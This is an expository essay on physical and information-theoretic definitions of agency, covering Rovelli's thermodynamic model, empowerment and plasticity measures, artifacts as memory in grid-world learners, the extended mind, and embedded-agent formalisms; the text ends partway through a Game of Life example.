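People think of agents as free to choose, though brains and bodies obey the same laws as everything else. Rovelli argues that calling something an agent is partly a statement about how we describe the world. In "If you compress a gas, it gets hotter," the "you" can be a person pushing a piston or wind driving a mass of air down a mountainside. The difference doesn't matter to someone studying the gas, who leaves out whatever moved the piston or the wind. For Rovelli, the agent is the system whose own causes a description leaves out. He calls this omission ignoring physical links.

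He distinguishes five kinds of agent, which can overlap:

| Kind | Source of its behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External | Anything, since the describer disregards it | A meteorite hitting the Moon |
| Internal | Complex workings that someone could reconstruct | A computer that controls a door |
| Random | Laws that involve genuine chance | A system governed by quantum chance |
| Independent | Internal workings too complex to reconstruct | A man deciding whether to open a door |
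| Supernatural | No physical law, not even a probabilistic one | None known |

Rovelli sets aside supernatural agents because they would contradict physics, and concentrates on independent ones. He characterizes independent agency by actions that are unpredictable and irreversible, have a detectable effect on the later macroscopic world, and produce information by making one of several alternatives actual.

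The computer and the man at the door differ only in whether anyone could predict what they will do. Suppose a woman finds a wallet, and her friends know her values well enough to be certain she will hand it in. Rovelli counts a system as an internal agent when high-level facts such as values or rules fully explain its choice, and he puts a chess computer in the same class. If the woman's values leave the choice open, microscopic details settle it and she is an independent agent. Biehl and Polani's chess computer similarly lost its ability to act when a screen displayed its memory.

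### Why actions affect only the future

The laws of an elastic collision work equally well in reverse. When one billiard ball strikes another, we say it changed the second ball's later velocity, and the collision does make a difference to that velocity if we hold the earlier one fixed. But if we hold the later velocity fixed, the collision makes a difference to the earlier one. Rovelli concludes that in this simple case the direction from cause to effect comes from our point of view.

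Human choices are different, because a person can bring about several macroscopic futures from the same macroscopic past. Rovelli argues that only the second law of thermodynamics can explain this asymmetry. The law holds that entropy, which measures how many detailed states fit a coarse description, tends to increase. Let $B_i(t)$ be the coarse state of the world at time $t$ if the agent takes alternative $i$, and suppose the agent acts between $t_a$ and $t_b$. Then

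$$B_i(t) = B_j(t) \ \text{ for all } i,j \text{ and } t<t_a, \qquad B_i(t) \neq B_j(t) \ \text{ for some } i,j \text{ and } t>t_b$$

Deterministic laws permit this branching, because many detailed states fit the same coarse past and small differences between them can grow.

The condition sets no minimum time for the branches to stay apart. Rovelli also includes the agent in the coarse state, so a difference inside the agent could satisfy the condition. The woman who multiplies 17 by 24 in her head might therefore satisfy it under a description detailed enough to include what she is thinking. Only the four marks and Rovelli's model involve an effect on something outside the agent.

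### A hot agent in a cool world

In the model, an agent at temperature $T_a$ sits in a world at a lower temperature $T_w$. The world has $N$ parts, all with the same average energy. The agent touches one part at random every $\mathcal{T}$ seconds, on average, and passes it some heat. That part then has more energy than the rest for a while, and in this sense the agent has picked one of $N$ alternatives.

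The heat per contact depends on how fast the agent cools. If $\tau_a$ is the agent's relaxation time, Rovelli assumes that $dT_a/dt = -T_a/\tau_a$, so the agent loses a fraction $\mathcal{T}/\tau_a$ of its temperature per contact. With heat capacity $C$, the energy it passes on is

$$Q = C\,T_a\,\frac{\mathcal{T}}{\tau_a}$$

A body that gives up heat $Q$ at temperature $T$ loses entropy $Q/T$, and a body that absorbs the heat gains $Q/T$ at its own temperature. The world is cooler, so it gains more entropy than the agent loses:

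$$\Delta S = \frac{Q}{T_w} - \frac{Q}{T_a} = C\,\frac{\mathcal{T}}{\tau_a}\,\frac{T_a - T_w}{T_w}$$

Suppose the heat capacity is $10^5 k$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, which is roughly that of a speck of solid with 33,000 atoms. Let $\mathcal{T}/\tau_a$ be $10^{-3}$, and let the agent be 10 per cent hotter than the world. Each contact then transfers $100\,kT_a$, which equals $110\,kT_w$. The agent loses $100k$ of entropy and the world gains $110k$, so total entropy rises by $10k$.

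### How many alternatives there can be

Picking one of $N$ equally likely alternatives produces $\log_2 N$ bits of information. Rovelli argues that this information has to come from somewhere and that the increase in entropy is the only possible source, so it can't exceed $\Delta S$. Setting $k$ to 1, he obtains

$$N < 2^{\,\frac{\mathcal{T}}{\tau_a}\frac{C\,(T_a-T_w)}{T_w}}$$

In the example, entropy increases by $10k$. One bit corresponds to $k \ln 2$, or about $0.69k$, so this increase covers 14.4 bits and the limit is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 alternatives. The example's exponent of 10, applied to base 2, gives fewer than 1,024 alternatives, but that treats $k$ as one bit. Rovelli also treats the relation as approximate in his *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), where he puts the entropy increase for a trace that holds information $I$ at about $kI$.

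The limit depends even more on how the agent cools. Under Rovelli's assumption, an agent would keep cooling towards absolute zero even after reaching the temperature of its surroundings. In an earlier paper on memory, he instead uses a law under which heat flows more slowly as two temperatures approach each other. With that law, $T_a$ in the formula for $Q$ becomes $T_a - T_w$. Each contact in the example then transfers only $10\,kT_w$, and the entropy rises by about $0.91k$. The limit is then 2.5 alternatives in natural units, enough for a choice between two, but 1.9 in Rovelli's units, too few for any choice.

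His qualitative conclusion holds either way. If the agent and the world have the same temperature, the exponent is zero and no choice is possible. To choose between two alternatives, the agent needs excess thermal energy $C(T_a-T_w)$ much greater than $kT_w$, so that its action stands out from the random motion around it.

It is less clear that the bound follows from the model, because the number of parts doesn't appear in the calculation of the heat. If the same world were divided into a million parts, a contact would presumably still heat one of them, even though $10k$ of entropy is too little, under the bound, for a choice among a million. Rovelli doesn't explain what would prevent this, so the bound rests on his premise that information requires a sufficient increase in entropy.

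### How long the effect lasts

The heated part doesn't stay hot. Rovelli assumes that the world evens out differences between its parts within a relaxation time $\tau_w$ that is much shorter than the interval between contacts, and that this interval is in turn much shorter than the agent's own relaxation time:

$$\tau_w \ll \mathcal{T} \ll \tau_a$$

Suppose contacts happen once an hour. The agent's relaxation time in the example is then a thousand hours, about six weeks, while the world's must be far less than an hour, say one minute. Just after a contact, the heated part has a surplus of $110\,kT_w$. If the surplus decays exponentially, less than $1\,kT_w$ remains after five minutes, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary thermal fluctuations. For most of the hour, nobody could tell by examining the world which part the agent had heated.

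At the coarse level, the branches have merged again. Even the world's overall temperature is unchanged, because Rovelli assumes for simplicity that the world has infinite heat capacity. The agent is a thousandth cooler, but that change is internal and the same whichever part it touched.

In his conclusion, Rovelli writes that memory and agency both "need long thermalization times" to hold the memory or the effect of the action. This doesn't fit well with the model, in which the agent's long relaxation time keeps it hot, but the relaxation time that determines how long the effect lasts is short.

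In *Memory and entropy*, Rovelli (2020) imagines heavy balls flying around a room where pendulums hang almost still, and now and then a ball hits a pendulum and sets it swinging. Until friction brings that pendulum to rest, anyone who sees it swinging widely can infer that a ball hit it. The balls are the hot system, and the pendulums are the cool one that keeps the trace. Rovelli adapts this model to agency by reversing the roles, so that the agent corresponds to the balls and the world to the pendulums.

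For a trace to last a time $t_m$ during a period of observation $t_{\text{tot}}$, three conditions are sufficient:

1. The two systems take longer than $t_{\text{tot}}$ to reach a common temperature.
2. The system that makes the trace is hotter than the system that keeps it.
3. The system that keeps the trace takes longer than $t_m$ to settle down by itself.

The duration $t_m$ can be of any length. In the published version of *Memory and Entropy*, Rovelli (2022) compares the rings that a stone makes in a pond with a crater on the Moon, and gives both the same thermodynamic structure. The water quickly turns the rings into heat, while erosion takes far longer to remove the crater.

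A longer-lasting trace does have one advantage in the memory model. If $\tau_m$ is the time for which a single trace survives and $\tau_{em}$ the time the two systems take to reach a common temperature, the information in the memory at any moment satisfies

$$I < \frac{C_m\,(T_e-T_m)^2}{k\,T_e\,T_m}\left(1-e^{-\tau_m/\tau_{em}}\right)$$

where $T_e$ is the temperature of the hot environment, and $T_m$ and $C_m$ are the temperature and heat capacity of the memory. For a memory with heat capacity $10^5k$ and an environment 10 per cent hotter, the limit is 0.91 natural units when $\tau_m/\tau_{em}$ is a thousandth, and 9.05 when it is a hundredth. Traces that survive ten times as long let the memory hold about ten times as much, because more of them exist at once. The corresponding limit for action doesn't contain $\tau_w$ at all. The agent has just as many alternatives if the world forgets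 its choice in a second as if it forgets in a minute.

This difference reflects two meanings of "information". For Rovelli, an agent produces information when one of several possibilities becomes actual, even if every sign of the choice later disappears. A memory contains information only while its state is correlated with the past event.

The account therefore requires an independent agent's effect to be macroscopic and to last only long enough to be detectable, which in the model is about $\tau_w$. "Long" relaxation times could mean long compared with the time it takes to observe the effect, and the four marks don't require a longer time than that.

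Rovelli's account also mixes two readings of the requirement. Comparing branches concerns what the agent could bring about, which is the capacity reading, while the criterion of a detectable effect concerns what the agent actually does to the world. The night watchman, for example, has the capacity, but his guarding leaves no trace. This difference doesn't show up in the model because every contact there heats something.

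### Clearing the way for the next trace

Rovelli needs a short $\tau_w$ so that the world returns to a uniform temperature before each contact. Otherwise a hot part might be left over from an earlier choice. Wolpert and Kipper (2024), in *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law*, make this kind of preparation central to their explanation of why records are always of the past.

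On one account, a memory is any system whose present state gives information about the outside world at another time. Some memories give information about both the past and the future. If you know which program a computer is running, you can use the contents of one part of its memory to work out what another part contained earlier or will contain later. Footprints, photographs and craters give information only about the past, because reading them requires knowing what the surface was like before the event. For example, we can infer from footprints that someone crossed a beach because we know the tide had smoothed the sand beforehand.

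Wolpert and Kipper argue that the second law is involved in this resetting in all the known examples. Waves smooth many different patterns of sand into the same surface, which reduces the entropy of the pattern while the total entropy of beach and waves increases. In Rovelli's model the world resets itself, so the same process erases the trace of the last action and prepares the world for the next one.

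Sand on the beach hardly moves by itself, so it can hold a footprint for hours until a separate process wipes it smooth. A world that settled slowly and had an outside process to reset it could likewise keep the effect of an action for a long time and still be ready for another. This would reconcile Rovelli's model with his remark about long relaxation times, although he doesn't propose it.

Wolpert and Kipper also describe a trace quite unlike a hot spot. Someone enters a cave and finds that some of the stones on the floor spell "Help!". The stones lay scattered at random before anyone touched them, so the initial pattern had higher entropy than the trace. Rovelli could reply that whoever moved the stones gave off heat, and that total entropy still increased. But his formula describes heat passing from a hot agent to one part of a cooler world, not how someone arranges stones.

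His own example of a photographic plate points to another gap. The energy of the photon that marks the plate may be negligible, because the grains are already unstable and the photon only triggers their change. Many human actions work the same way. A person who presses a light switch supplies almost none of the energy that lights the room, so we can infer little from the heat available in her finger about how many lamps she could choose between.

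### Whether choosing must produce entropy

Ebtekar and Hutter (2024) start from causes instead of entropy in *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps*. In one of their toy worlds, a walker starts at position 0 and moves one step left, one step right or not at all, each with probability one third. A memory then copies the walker's position. The walker moves at random again, but the memory still holds the earlier position.

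The walker's first move raises the entropy of the coarse description by $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, which is the information produced by a random choice among three alternatives. In this world, copying the position into memory leaves a trace of the move but adds no entropy, because the memory's new state follows from the walker's. Ebtekar and Hutter also cite work by Charles Bennett showing that resetting a memory need not increase entropy in principle, though it almost always does in practice. They warn that their worlds are too simple to support definite conclusions about the real universe.

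They also define a decision as the output of an algorithm that estimates the outcomes of many different actions, and they reject the idea that it has to be random. A chess computer that compares moves makes decisions in this sense even if an engineer can predict every move, whereas Rovelli would call that predictable computer an internal agent and say that its choice produces no entropy. Their view seems closer to the ordinary meaning of choosing, since someone who picks the cheaper of two otherwise identical train tickets has made a choice, even if it was predictable.

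Parrondo (2026), in *Is entropy objective?*, argues that a system's entropy depends on which quantities its description includes, but is objective once someone has chosen them. In one example, a cosmic ray strikes a gas molecule and gives it a thousand times its usual thermal energy. The molecule slows down irreversibly, since its chance of regaining that energy through ordinary collisions is about $e^{-1000}$, while the large-scale properties of the gas stay the same. Rovelli holds that traces and actions make no sense at the microscopic level, but a description that includes this molecule's energy would contain a brief trace of the cosmic ray. A description of the gas by temperature and pressure would not.

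### Whether this notion of agency is too weak

Rovelli's four conditions for an independent agent are weak enough that things nobody would call agents meet them. For example, a campfire among damp stones might spit out a spark every few minutes. Nobody can predict which stone the next spark will hit, and the heat won't flow back into the fire. The spark hits one of many stones it could have hit and leaves that stone detectably warmer for a moment. The fire appears to meet all four conditions, although it has no goals.

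Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti raise an objection of this kind in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*. They read Rovelli as counting every interacting physical system as an agent, and ask why anyone should then speak of agency rather than interaction. They add that such a thin notion doesn't even help with interpreting quantum mechanics, where Rovelli holds that a system's state is always relative to another system, which can be of any kind.

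This is true of what Rovelli calls agency in a wide sense, but he reserves independent agency for a narrower class. Two colliding billiard balls don't have independent agency, because their collision is reversible. The narrower class is still very wide, since it includes the campfire.

Barzegar and colleagues propose instead that an agent is a system that processes information, models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. At the lowest level, the model only has to sort incoming data into categories. More complex agents have feedback between their models or draw on stored patterns from their own past, and the most complex imagine situations they have never met. The campfire is not an agent under this definition because it doesn't use such sorting to determine where its sparks go. A thermostat would presumably qualify at the lowest level, since it sorts temperatures into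 "too cold" and "warm enough" and uses the result to switch the heating on or off.

Their own criterion may also be too weak. They require a system to have more than one degree of freedom, but say that even a single electron could in principle count if it categorized its surroundings using its position and spin. They admit that this is counterintuitive, and suggest either accepting many grades of agency or raising the threshold. Whether a system qualifies also depends on how someone describes it. For example, an atom can qualify as a collection of particles but not as a single unit. They don't explain how an electron would use its categories to guide a later interaction, though that part of the definition matters most for excluding trivial cases.

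Barzegar and colleagues require an agent to keep interacting with its surroundings, so complexity alone does not make a system an agent. They don't require the results of those interactions to last, but information inside the agent must last at least until the agent uses it. In terms of Rovelli's memory model, the part of the agent that stores the information must settle down more slowly than the agent responds.

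*On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time* (2013) gives two further conditions for such a store. It must be able to record more than one thing, just as Rovelli's agent must have more than one alternative, and its correlation with what it records must survive small disturbances.

Even inside the agent, the information need not last forever. Barzegar and colleagues compare their agents with a system described by the physicist James Hartle, which keeps snapshots of its surroundings in a row of registers. Each new snapshot goes into the first register, the others move along by one, and the system erases the oldest. With four registers and one snapshot a second, it would keep each snapshot for only four seconds, but could still use it to decide what to do next.

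## Effects that return to the agent

If someone posts a letter abroad and never hears back, the letter may change the recipient's life without affecting anything the sender later sees or hears. For Rovelli, the letter leaves a trace as long as somebody could detect it. Other accounts count only effects that the agent itself can later sense. Franklin and Graesser, for example, require an agent's actions to influence its later input.

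### Empowerment

In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) describe empowerment as an agent's potential to "imprint" information on its environment and pick it up again through its sensors. They wanted a quantity that an organism could use to judge which situations are good to be in when it has no particular goal. A bacterium surrounded by sugar, a chimpanzee with status in its group and a person with money in the bank all have more options as a result, and empowerment measures those options in bits.

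The definition treats actions as messages that an agent sends to its own sensors through the world. The $n$-step empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a_1,\ldots,a_n)} I(A_1,\ldots,A_n;\,S_{n+1})$$

Here $A_1$ to $A_n$ are the next $n$ actions, $S_{n+1}$ is the sensor reading just after the last action, and $p$ is a probability distribution over the whole action sequence. The maximum is over all such distributions, so it doesn't depend on how the agent actually behaves. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. The caretaker who always switches on the lamp still has one bit of empowerment over it, because he could have left it off and would have seen the difference.

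Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* that when each action always has the same result from a given state, an agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings it can bring about. Suppose a robot senses its position on a grid and can move one square in any of four directions or stay put. On an open floor it can reach five squares in one step, which gives 2.3 bits. In a dead end it can reach only two, which gives one bit. Over two steps on the open floor it has 25 possible sequences of actions, but they lead to only 13 squares, so its empowerment is 3.7 bits.

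An effect that the agent can't sense adds nothing to its empowerment, even if the effect lasts for years. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but can't sense where the box is. Some later work measures the channel to the future state of the world instead of the channel to the agent's sensors. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses the agent's own observations unless it states otherwise, and its result depends on the chosen time horizon and on how finely one distinguishes the readings.

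Empowerment concerns effects that the agent could have and that would return to it, so it combines two readings of the persistence requirement. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death. Requiring nonzero empowerment for agency would be too strict, because it could exclude a paralysed person who can still do sums.

### A bit set once or at every step

Suppose an agent can see a bit that flips with probability 0.1 at each step. If the agent sets the bit once and then waits, the channel from its choice to what it later sees carries the most information when it chooses 0 and 1 equally often. This maximum is 0.53 bits after one step and 0.008 bits after ten, by the earlier formula for a decaying bit.

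If the agent can set the bit again at every step, each setting replaces the one before, so the final reading depends only on the last action, taken one step earlier. The agent's empowerment is therefore 0.53 bits over either ten steps or a thousand, and it would be the same in a world that erased every change after two steps. Ordinary empowerment measures how much an agent can influence a later reading, so even over a long horizon it doesn't show that any single action has a lasting effect.

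Some versions count every reading along the way instead of only the last. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) does this for a person who can adjust each action to what they have just observed. For the bit, the two methods give these values:

| Readings counted | Set once, then wait (bits) | Set at every step (bits) |
|---|---|---|
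| The reading after 1 step | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| The reading after 10 steps | 0.008 | 0.53 |
| All 10 readings together | 0.53 | 5.3 |

When the agent sets the bit only once, the first reading already contains all the information about the setting that later readings could provide, so later readings add nothing to the total. Only the value for a single action followed by a wait shows how quickly the action's effect fades.

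### Influencing and being influenced

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) pair empowerment with plasticity, which measures influence in the opposite direction, from an agent's observations to its actions. A thermostat has plasticity because its readings affect when it switches the heating on, whereas a timer that starts the heating at six every morning has none.

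Ordinary mutual information can't tell these two directions apart, because it is the same whichever variable influences the other. Abel and colleagues therefore build on directed information, which Massey proposed in 1990:

$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\,O_i \mid O_{1:i-1})$$

Each term measures how much information the actions so far provide about the newest observation, beyond what the earlier observations provide. The corresponding sum in the other direction measures how much information past observations provide about each new action. The two sums add up to the ordinary mutual information between the whole sequences of actions and observations.

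Abel and colleagues extend this measure to separate periods, so that one can ask how actions in steps $a$ to $b$ influence observations in steps $c$ to $d$. They then define

$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} I(A_{a:b} \to O_{c:d}) \qquad \text{plasticity} = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} I(O_{a:b} \to A_{c:d})$$

where $\Lambda$ is a set of policies that the agent might follow and $\mathcal{E}$ a set of environments that it might be in. Either set can contain just one member.

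Even when the periods can be chosen freely, the measure does not count lasting effects that the agent has already observed. Suppose a woman tosses a coin on Monday to decide whether to paint her front door red or blue, and sees the door every day. Her choice contributes one bit to Monday's observation and nothing to Friday's, because by Friday she already knows the colour. If she instead paints the door with her eyes shut and first sees it on Friday, the whole bit counts towards Friday's observation, although the paint lasts equally well in both cases.

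Abel and colleagues say that their definition reduces to that of Klyubin and colleagues when the agent chooses all its actions in advance. But their proof counts the observations at every step, while the original definition counts only the last. For the bit that the agent sets ten times, counting every step gives 5.3 bits, and counting only the last gives 0.53.

The paper's main result is that, for any agent and environment, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. The agent and the environment are each defined as a rule that produces the next symbol from the history so far, so swapping their names does not change the mathematics. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's influence on Bob's play is the same quantity as Bob's responsiveness to hers. The proof is this swap, so the result is close to a restatement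 of the definitions. It still shows that no improvement to an agent can give it empowerment in an environment that ignores its actions.

The trade-off between the two capacities is less obvious. Over the same $n$ steps, an agent's empowerment and plasticity in a given environment satisfy

$$\text{empowerment} + \text{plasticity} \leq n \log_2 \min(|\mathcal{A}|, |\mathcal{O}|)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ and $|\mathcal{O}|$ are the numbers of possible actions and observations. (The paper's general formula gives the length of a period as $b-a$, which is one step too short because the period includes both ends.) With two actions and two observations, the limit is one bit per step. If the agent's free choices determine every observation, the observations contain no news for it to respond to. If the observations determine every action, the actions add nothing that wasn't already in the observations.

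Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss determines the light. The lever is more likely to work with each room to the right, and in the last room it always works. The mouse can learn most from the light at the left end and influence it most at the right end. The bound is only an upper limit, so a mouse with a broken lever and a broken light can do neither. An agent can also alternate between learning and control.

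### Whether the two capacities make an agent

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. An agent's actions would then have to affect what it senses, but the effect could disappear as soon as the agent had sensed it. The player whose town a technician resets every midnight would qualify as an agent, because she sees the bridge she built during the day.

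The proposal depends on which policies and environments one considers. Abel and colleagues point out that if one considers only the agent's real policy and real environment, every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because its actions already determine what it will observe. Someone playing chess against a program that always answers the same moves in the same way would have no plasticity, however carefully she responded to its play. By the corresponding result for empowerment, the program would have none because it follows a fixed rule, so neither player would be an agent under the proposal.

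It makes more sense to ask what the system could bring about under other policies, and how its real policy would respond in other environments. A thermostat with a fixed rule then passes both tests. The timer still fails, because no environment would make it respond. On this version, however, empowerment is a property of the "empty shell" and no longer depends on the system's policy. Only plasticity depends on what controls the shell.

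### Marks that serve as memory

An effect that returns to an agent after a delay can be useful because it carries information about the past. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) study how far information in an agent's surroundings can replace its internal memory.

They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made some other particular observation earlier. In their example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. When she later sees the folded page, she can be sure that she once saw it unfolded. In symbols, $o$ is an artifact of a different observation $o'$ if

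$$P(O_{t'} = o' \mid O_t = o) = 1$$

for some earlier time $t'$.

Under this definition, an agent can have artifacts without having affected its surroundings. An artifact need not be a mark the agent made, or a mark at all. If the only way into a kitchen is through the hall, then seeing the kitchen is an artifact of seeing the hall.

The Artifact Reduction Theorem says that an agent can drop an observation from its history if an artifact of it is also there. Let $H$ be a history with $m$ observations, including an artifact and the earlier observation it refers to, and let $H'$ be the same history without that earlier observation. Then

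$$I(O_{t+1};H) = I(O_{t+1};H')$$

so the shorter history is just as informative about what the agent will observe next. The reason is that the artifact already determines the missing observation, which therefore adds no information. A history with several artifacts can lose several observations, provided that each artifact refers to a different one.

The proof assumes that the artifact determines when the earlier observation occurred. Alice can't tell from a folded corner whether she last read the book yesterday or a month ago, so the proof covers her case only if something else supplies the date. The theorem also counts observations in a history, and doesn't show that a learning system would need less memory in practice, which Martin and colleagues tested separately.

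### A path across a grid

In the experiments, a simulated agent has to find a goal on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. It can move in four directions. Each time it reaches the goal, it gets one point and returns to the start. Each square has its own faint pattern of 8 by 8 black and white pixels. The agent can see at most the nine squares around it, and cannot see walls, its own position or the goal.

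Martin and colleagues tested two kinds of learner and measured each one's memory by the number of values it can adjust. The simpler kind, linear Q-learning, estimates the future reward of each action by multiplying every pixel by a weight and adding the results. It had 16, 64, 256, 400 or 576 weights per action. The other kind, DQN, makes the estimate with a neural network, which had two or three layers of 4, 8, 16 or 32 units. Each condition had 30 runs with different random starting values.

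An agent counts as having moved some of its memory into the environment if it does at least as well with a visible path as a larger agent does without one. The table gives the average total reward of the linear agents.

| What the agent could see on the floor | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
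| Path eight steps longer | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Path that veers away from the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks, such as circles and squares | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The agent's own fading path | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

With the shortest path visible, an agent with 16 weights earned 6,467 points, more than three times as many as an agent with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the path replaced at most 48 weights per action, the difference between 64 and 16. But an agent without the path would need more than 64 weights to match the smaller agent's score, so the path seems to have replaced more than 48.

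Some of the advantage may not come from memory, because a linear agent with fewer weights also receives less of the view. With 16 weights, it receives only the 4 by 4 pixels at the centre. The neural networks all received the whole view, and most sizes of network also did better with the path. For three layers of 16 units, the average rose from 3,658 without the path to 4,313 with it.

The experimenters drew the shortest path before the agent arrived, so it is more like a signpost than a record of the agent's past. The path that veers away from the goal helped the largest linear agents just as much, probably because any clear mark makes it easier to tell squares apart. The comparison also doesn't isolate artifacts as Martin and colleagues define them. Every attempt begins on the same square, so any view other than the starting one guarantees that the agent saw the starting view earlier. Such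 views therefore count as artifacts under this definition, even in the grid without a path.

The random path and the landmarks did not help the linear agent with 16 weights. No neural network with the misleading path did significantly better than a larger network without it, although networks of the same size had higher averages with the path than without it.

### A path the agent makes itself

In the last row of the table, the agent makes its own path as it moves. Each move marks up to eight pixels between the old square and the new one, and a random process gradually erases them. The settings that Martin and colleagues report imply a half-life of about 100 steps for a mark on a grid of this size. This is their only experiment in which the agent has a lasting effect on its surroundings and that effect in turn influences the agent. The agent gets no reward for making or following the path.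 They tested only linear agents here, because the standard neural network learner could not handle surroundings that kept changing.

The evidence from the fading path is weaker. Only the agent with 256 weights met the test, by beating the pathless agent with 400 weights, which happened to do worse than the pathless agent with 256 weights. With 256 weights, the fading path raised the average by about 760 points, but the standard errors of the two averages were about 280 and 450, so the difference would probably not pass the same statistical test. With 64 weights, the path made almost no difference.

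These results suggest that an agent can benefit from its own lasting marks, at least when it has enough memory to use them. They don't suggest that it needs to leave marks to be an agent. The learners without a path left no marks on the grid, but they still sensed it, moved around it and became better at reaching the goal.

### Whether the marks are part of the agent

If marks on the floor serve as an agent's memory, one could argue that they are part of the agent. Clark and Chalmers argue similarly about people in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They claim that when part of the world does something we would call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the person's thinking.

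One of Clark and Chalmers' examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Turning it 90 degrees this way takes about 300 milliseconds, including 200 to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a brain implant did the same job, we would call it part of the player's thinking, so we should treat the button the same way.

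Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is good, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it.

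The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two claims in this argument. The first is that equipment outside the brain, such as a calculator that someone always carries and uses, can be part of a person's system for processing information. The second, which she considers more contentious, is that particular beliefs can be outside the brain. The first claim is enough to move the boundary of an agent, so one could count the fading path on the floor as part of the system that chooses the agent's moves without claiming that the path contains any of the agent's beliefs.

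Clark and Chalmers also consider the objection that real thinking must be portable, while a notebook is easy to lose. They reply that the resource must be reliably available when the person needs it, and that brains fail too, for instance during sleep or after an injury. By this standard, a path that fades over a few hundred steps is a poor candidate unless the agent keeps renewing it. A path that the experimenters painted is always there, but it fits the argument badly because Clark and Chalmers describe a two-way interaction between a person and an object, and the agent can't change the painted path.

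A useful mark need not last long, however. Clark and Chalmers mention fish that swim efficiently by pushing off swirls in the water, each of which helps for only a few moments. Some swirls form where water hits a rock, and the fish make others with well-timed flaps of their tails.

Counting the notebook as part of Otto would affect whether he meets the persistence requirement. Suppose his notes are the only changes he makes to his flat that last a week. He has had a lasting effect on his surroundings if his boundary is his skin, but not if the notebook is part of him, even though his actions are the same in both cases. The more he relies on the notebook, the stronger the case for including it, so the requirement would be hardest to meet for agents that depend most on their own lasting marks.

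One can also move the boundary inwards. Clark and Chalmers mention Herbert Simon's suggestion that memory inside the head is in effect an outside resource, which the real processes of thought search much as they search the world. They suspect that most people would find this view of the mind too small. On Simon's view, Inga changes her surroundings when she memorises the address, just as Otto does when he writes it down.

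## Agents computed by their own environment

The learners that left paths on a grid ran on a processor that nothing in the grid could affect. Otto's neurons, however, are in the same world as his notebook and obey the same physical laws, so events in that world can affect them. Some formal accounts therefore have the environment compute the agent, so that the agent's actions can affect whether it continues to exist, and in what form.

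### A program the environment may rewrite

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) develops its definition in two stages. The first stage stores the agent's program and memory inside the environment. At each step, the agent proposes a program for its next step, and the environment determines which program it gets. This could be the one it proposed, a damaged version, or an upgrade that an engineer installed. A machine with unlimited speed, outside the environment, still runs the program.

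Even at this stage, no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, there is an environment that gives it a reward of 0 at every step and all other agents a reward of 1.

In the second stage, the environment also runs the program. Orseau and Ring suggest imagining the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine reads and writes this tape like any other. The definition of the best agent is then

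$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1) \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the agent at step $t$, including its program and its memory. $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of agents before step $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ also includes the one at step $t$. $\Pi$ is the set of all possible agents, and $\Pi^{l}$ contains those no longer than $l$ bits. The environment $\rho$ gives the probability that an agent with a certain history becomes $\pi_t$ next. The utility $u$ assigns each history a number between 0 and 1, $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$, and the weights add up to 1. $V$ is the expected weighted utility of everything still to come, and $\pi^*$ is the initial program that maximizes $V$.

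The length limit $l$ applies only to the initial program, because without it the best program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret $l$ as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. After the first step, the environment determines how long the program is and how much computing it can do.

### A two-step case

In one of Orseau and Ring's examples, an agent in Conway's Game of Life starts as a square of cells. Its utility is 1 while a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", is intact, and 0 otherwise. Gliders from outside may destroy the heart.

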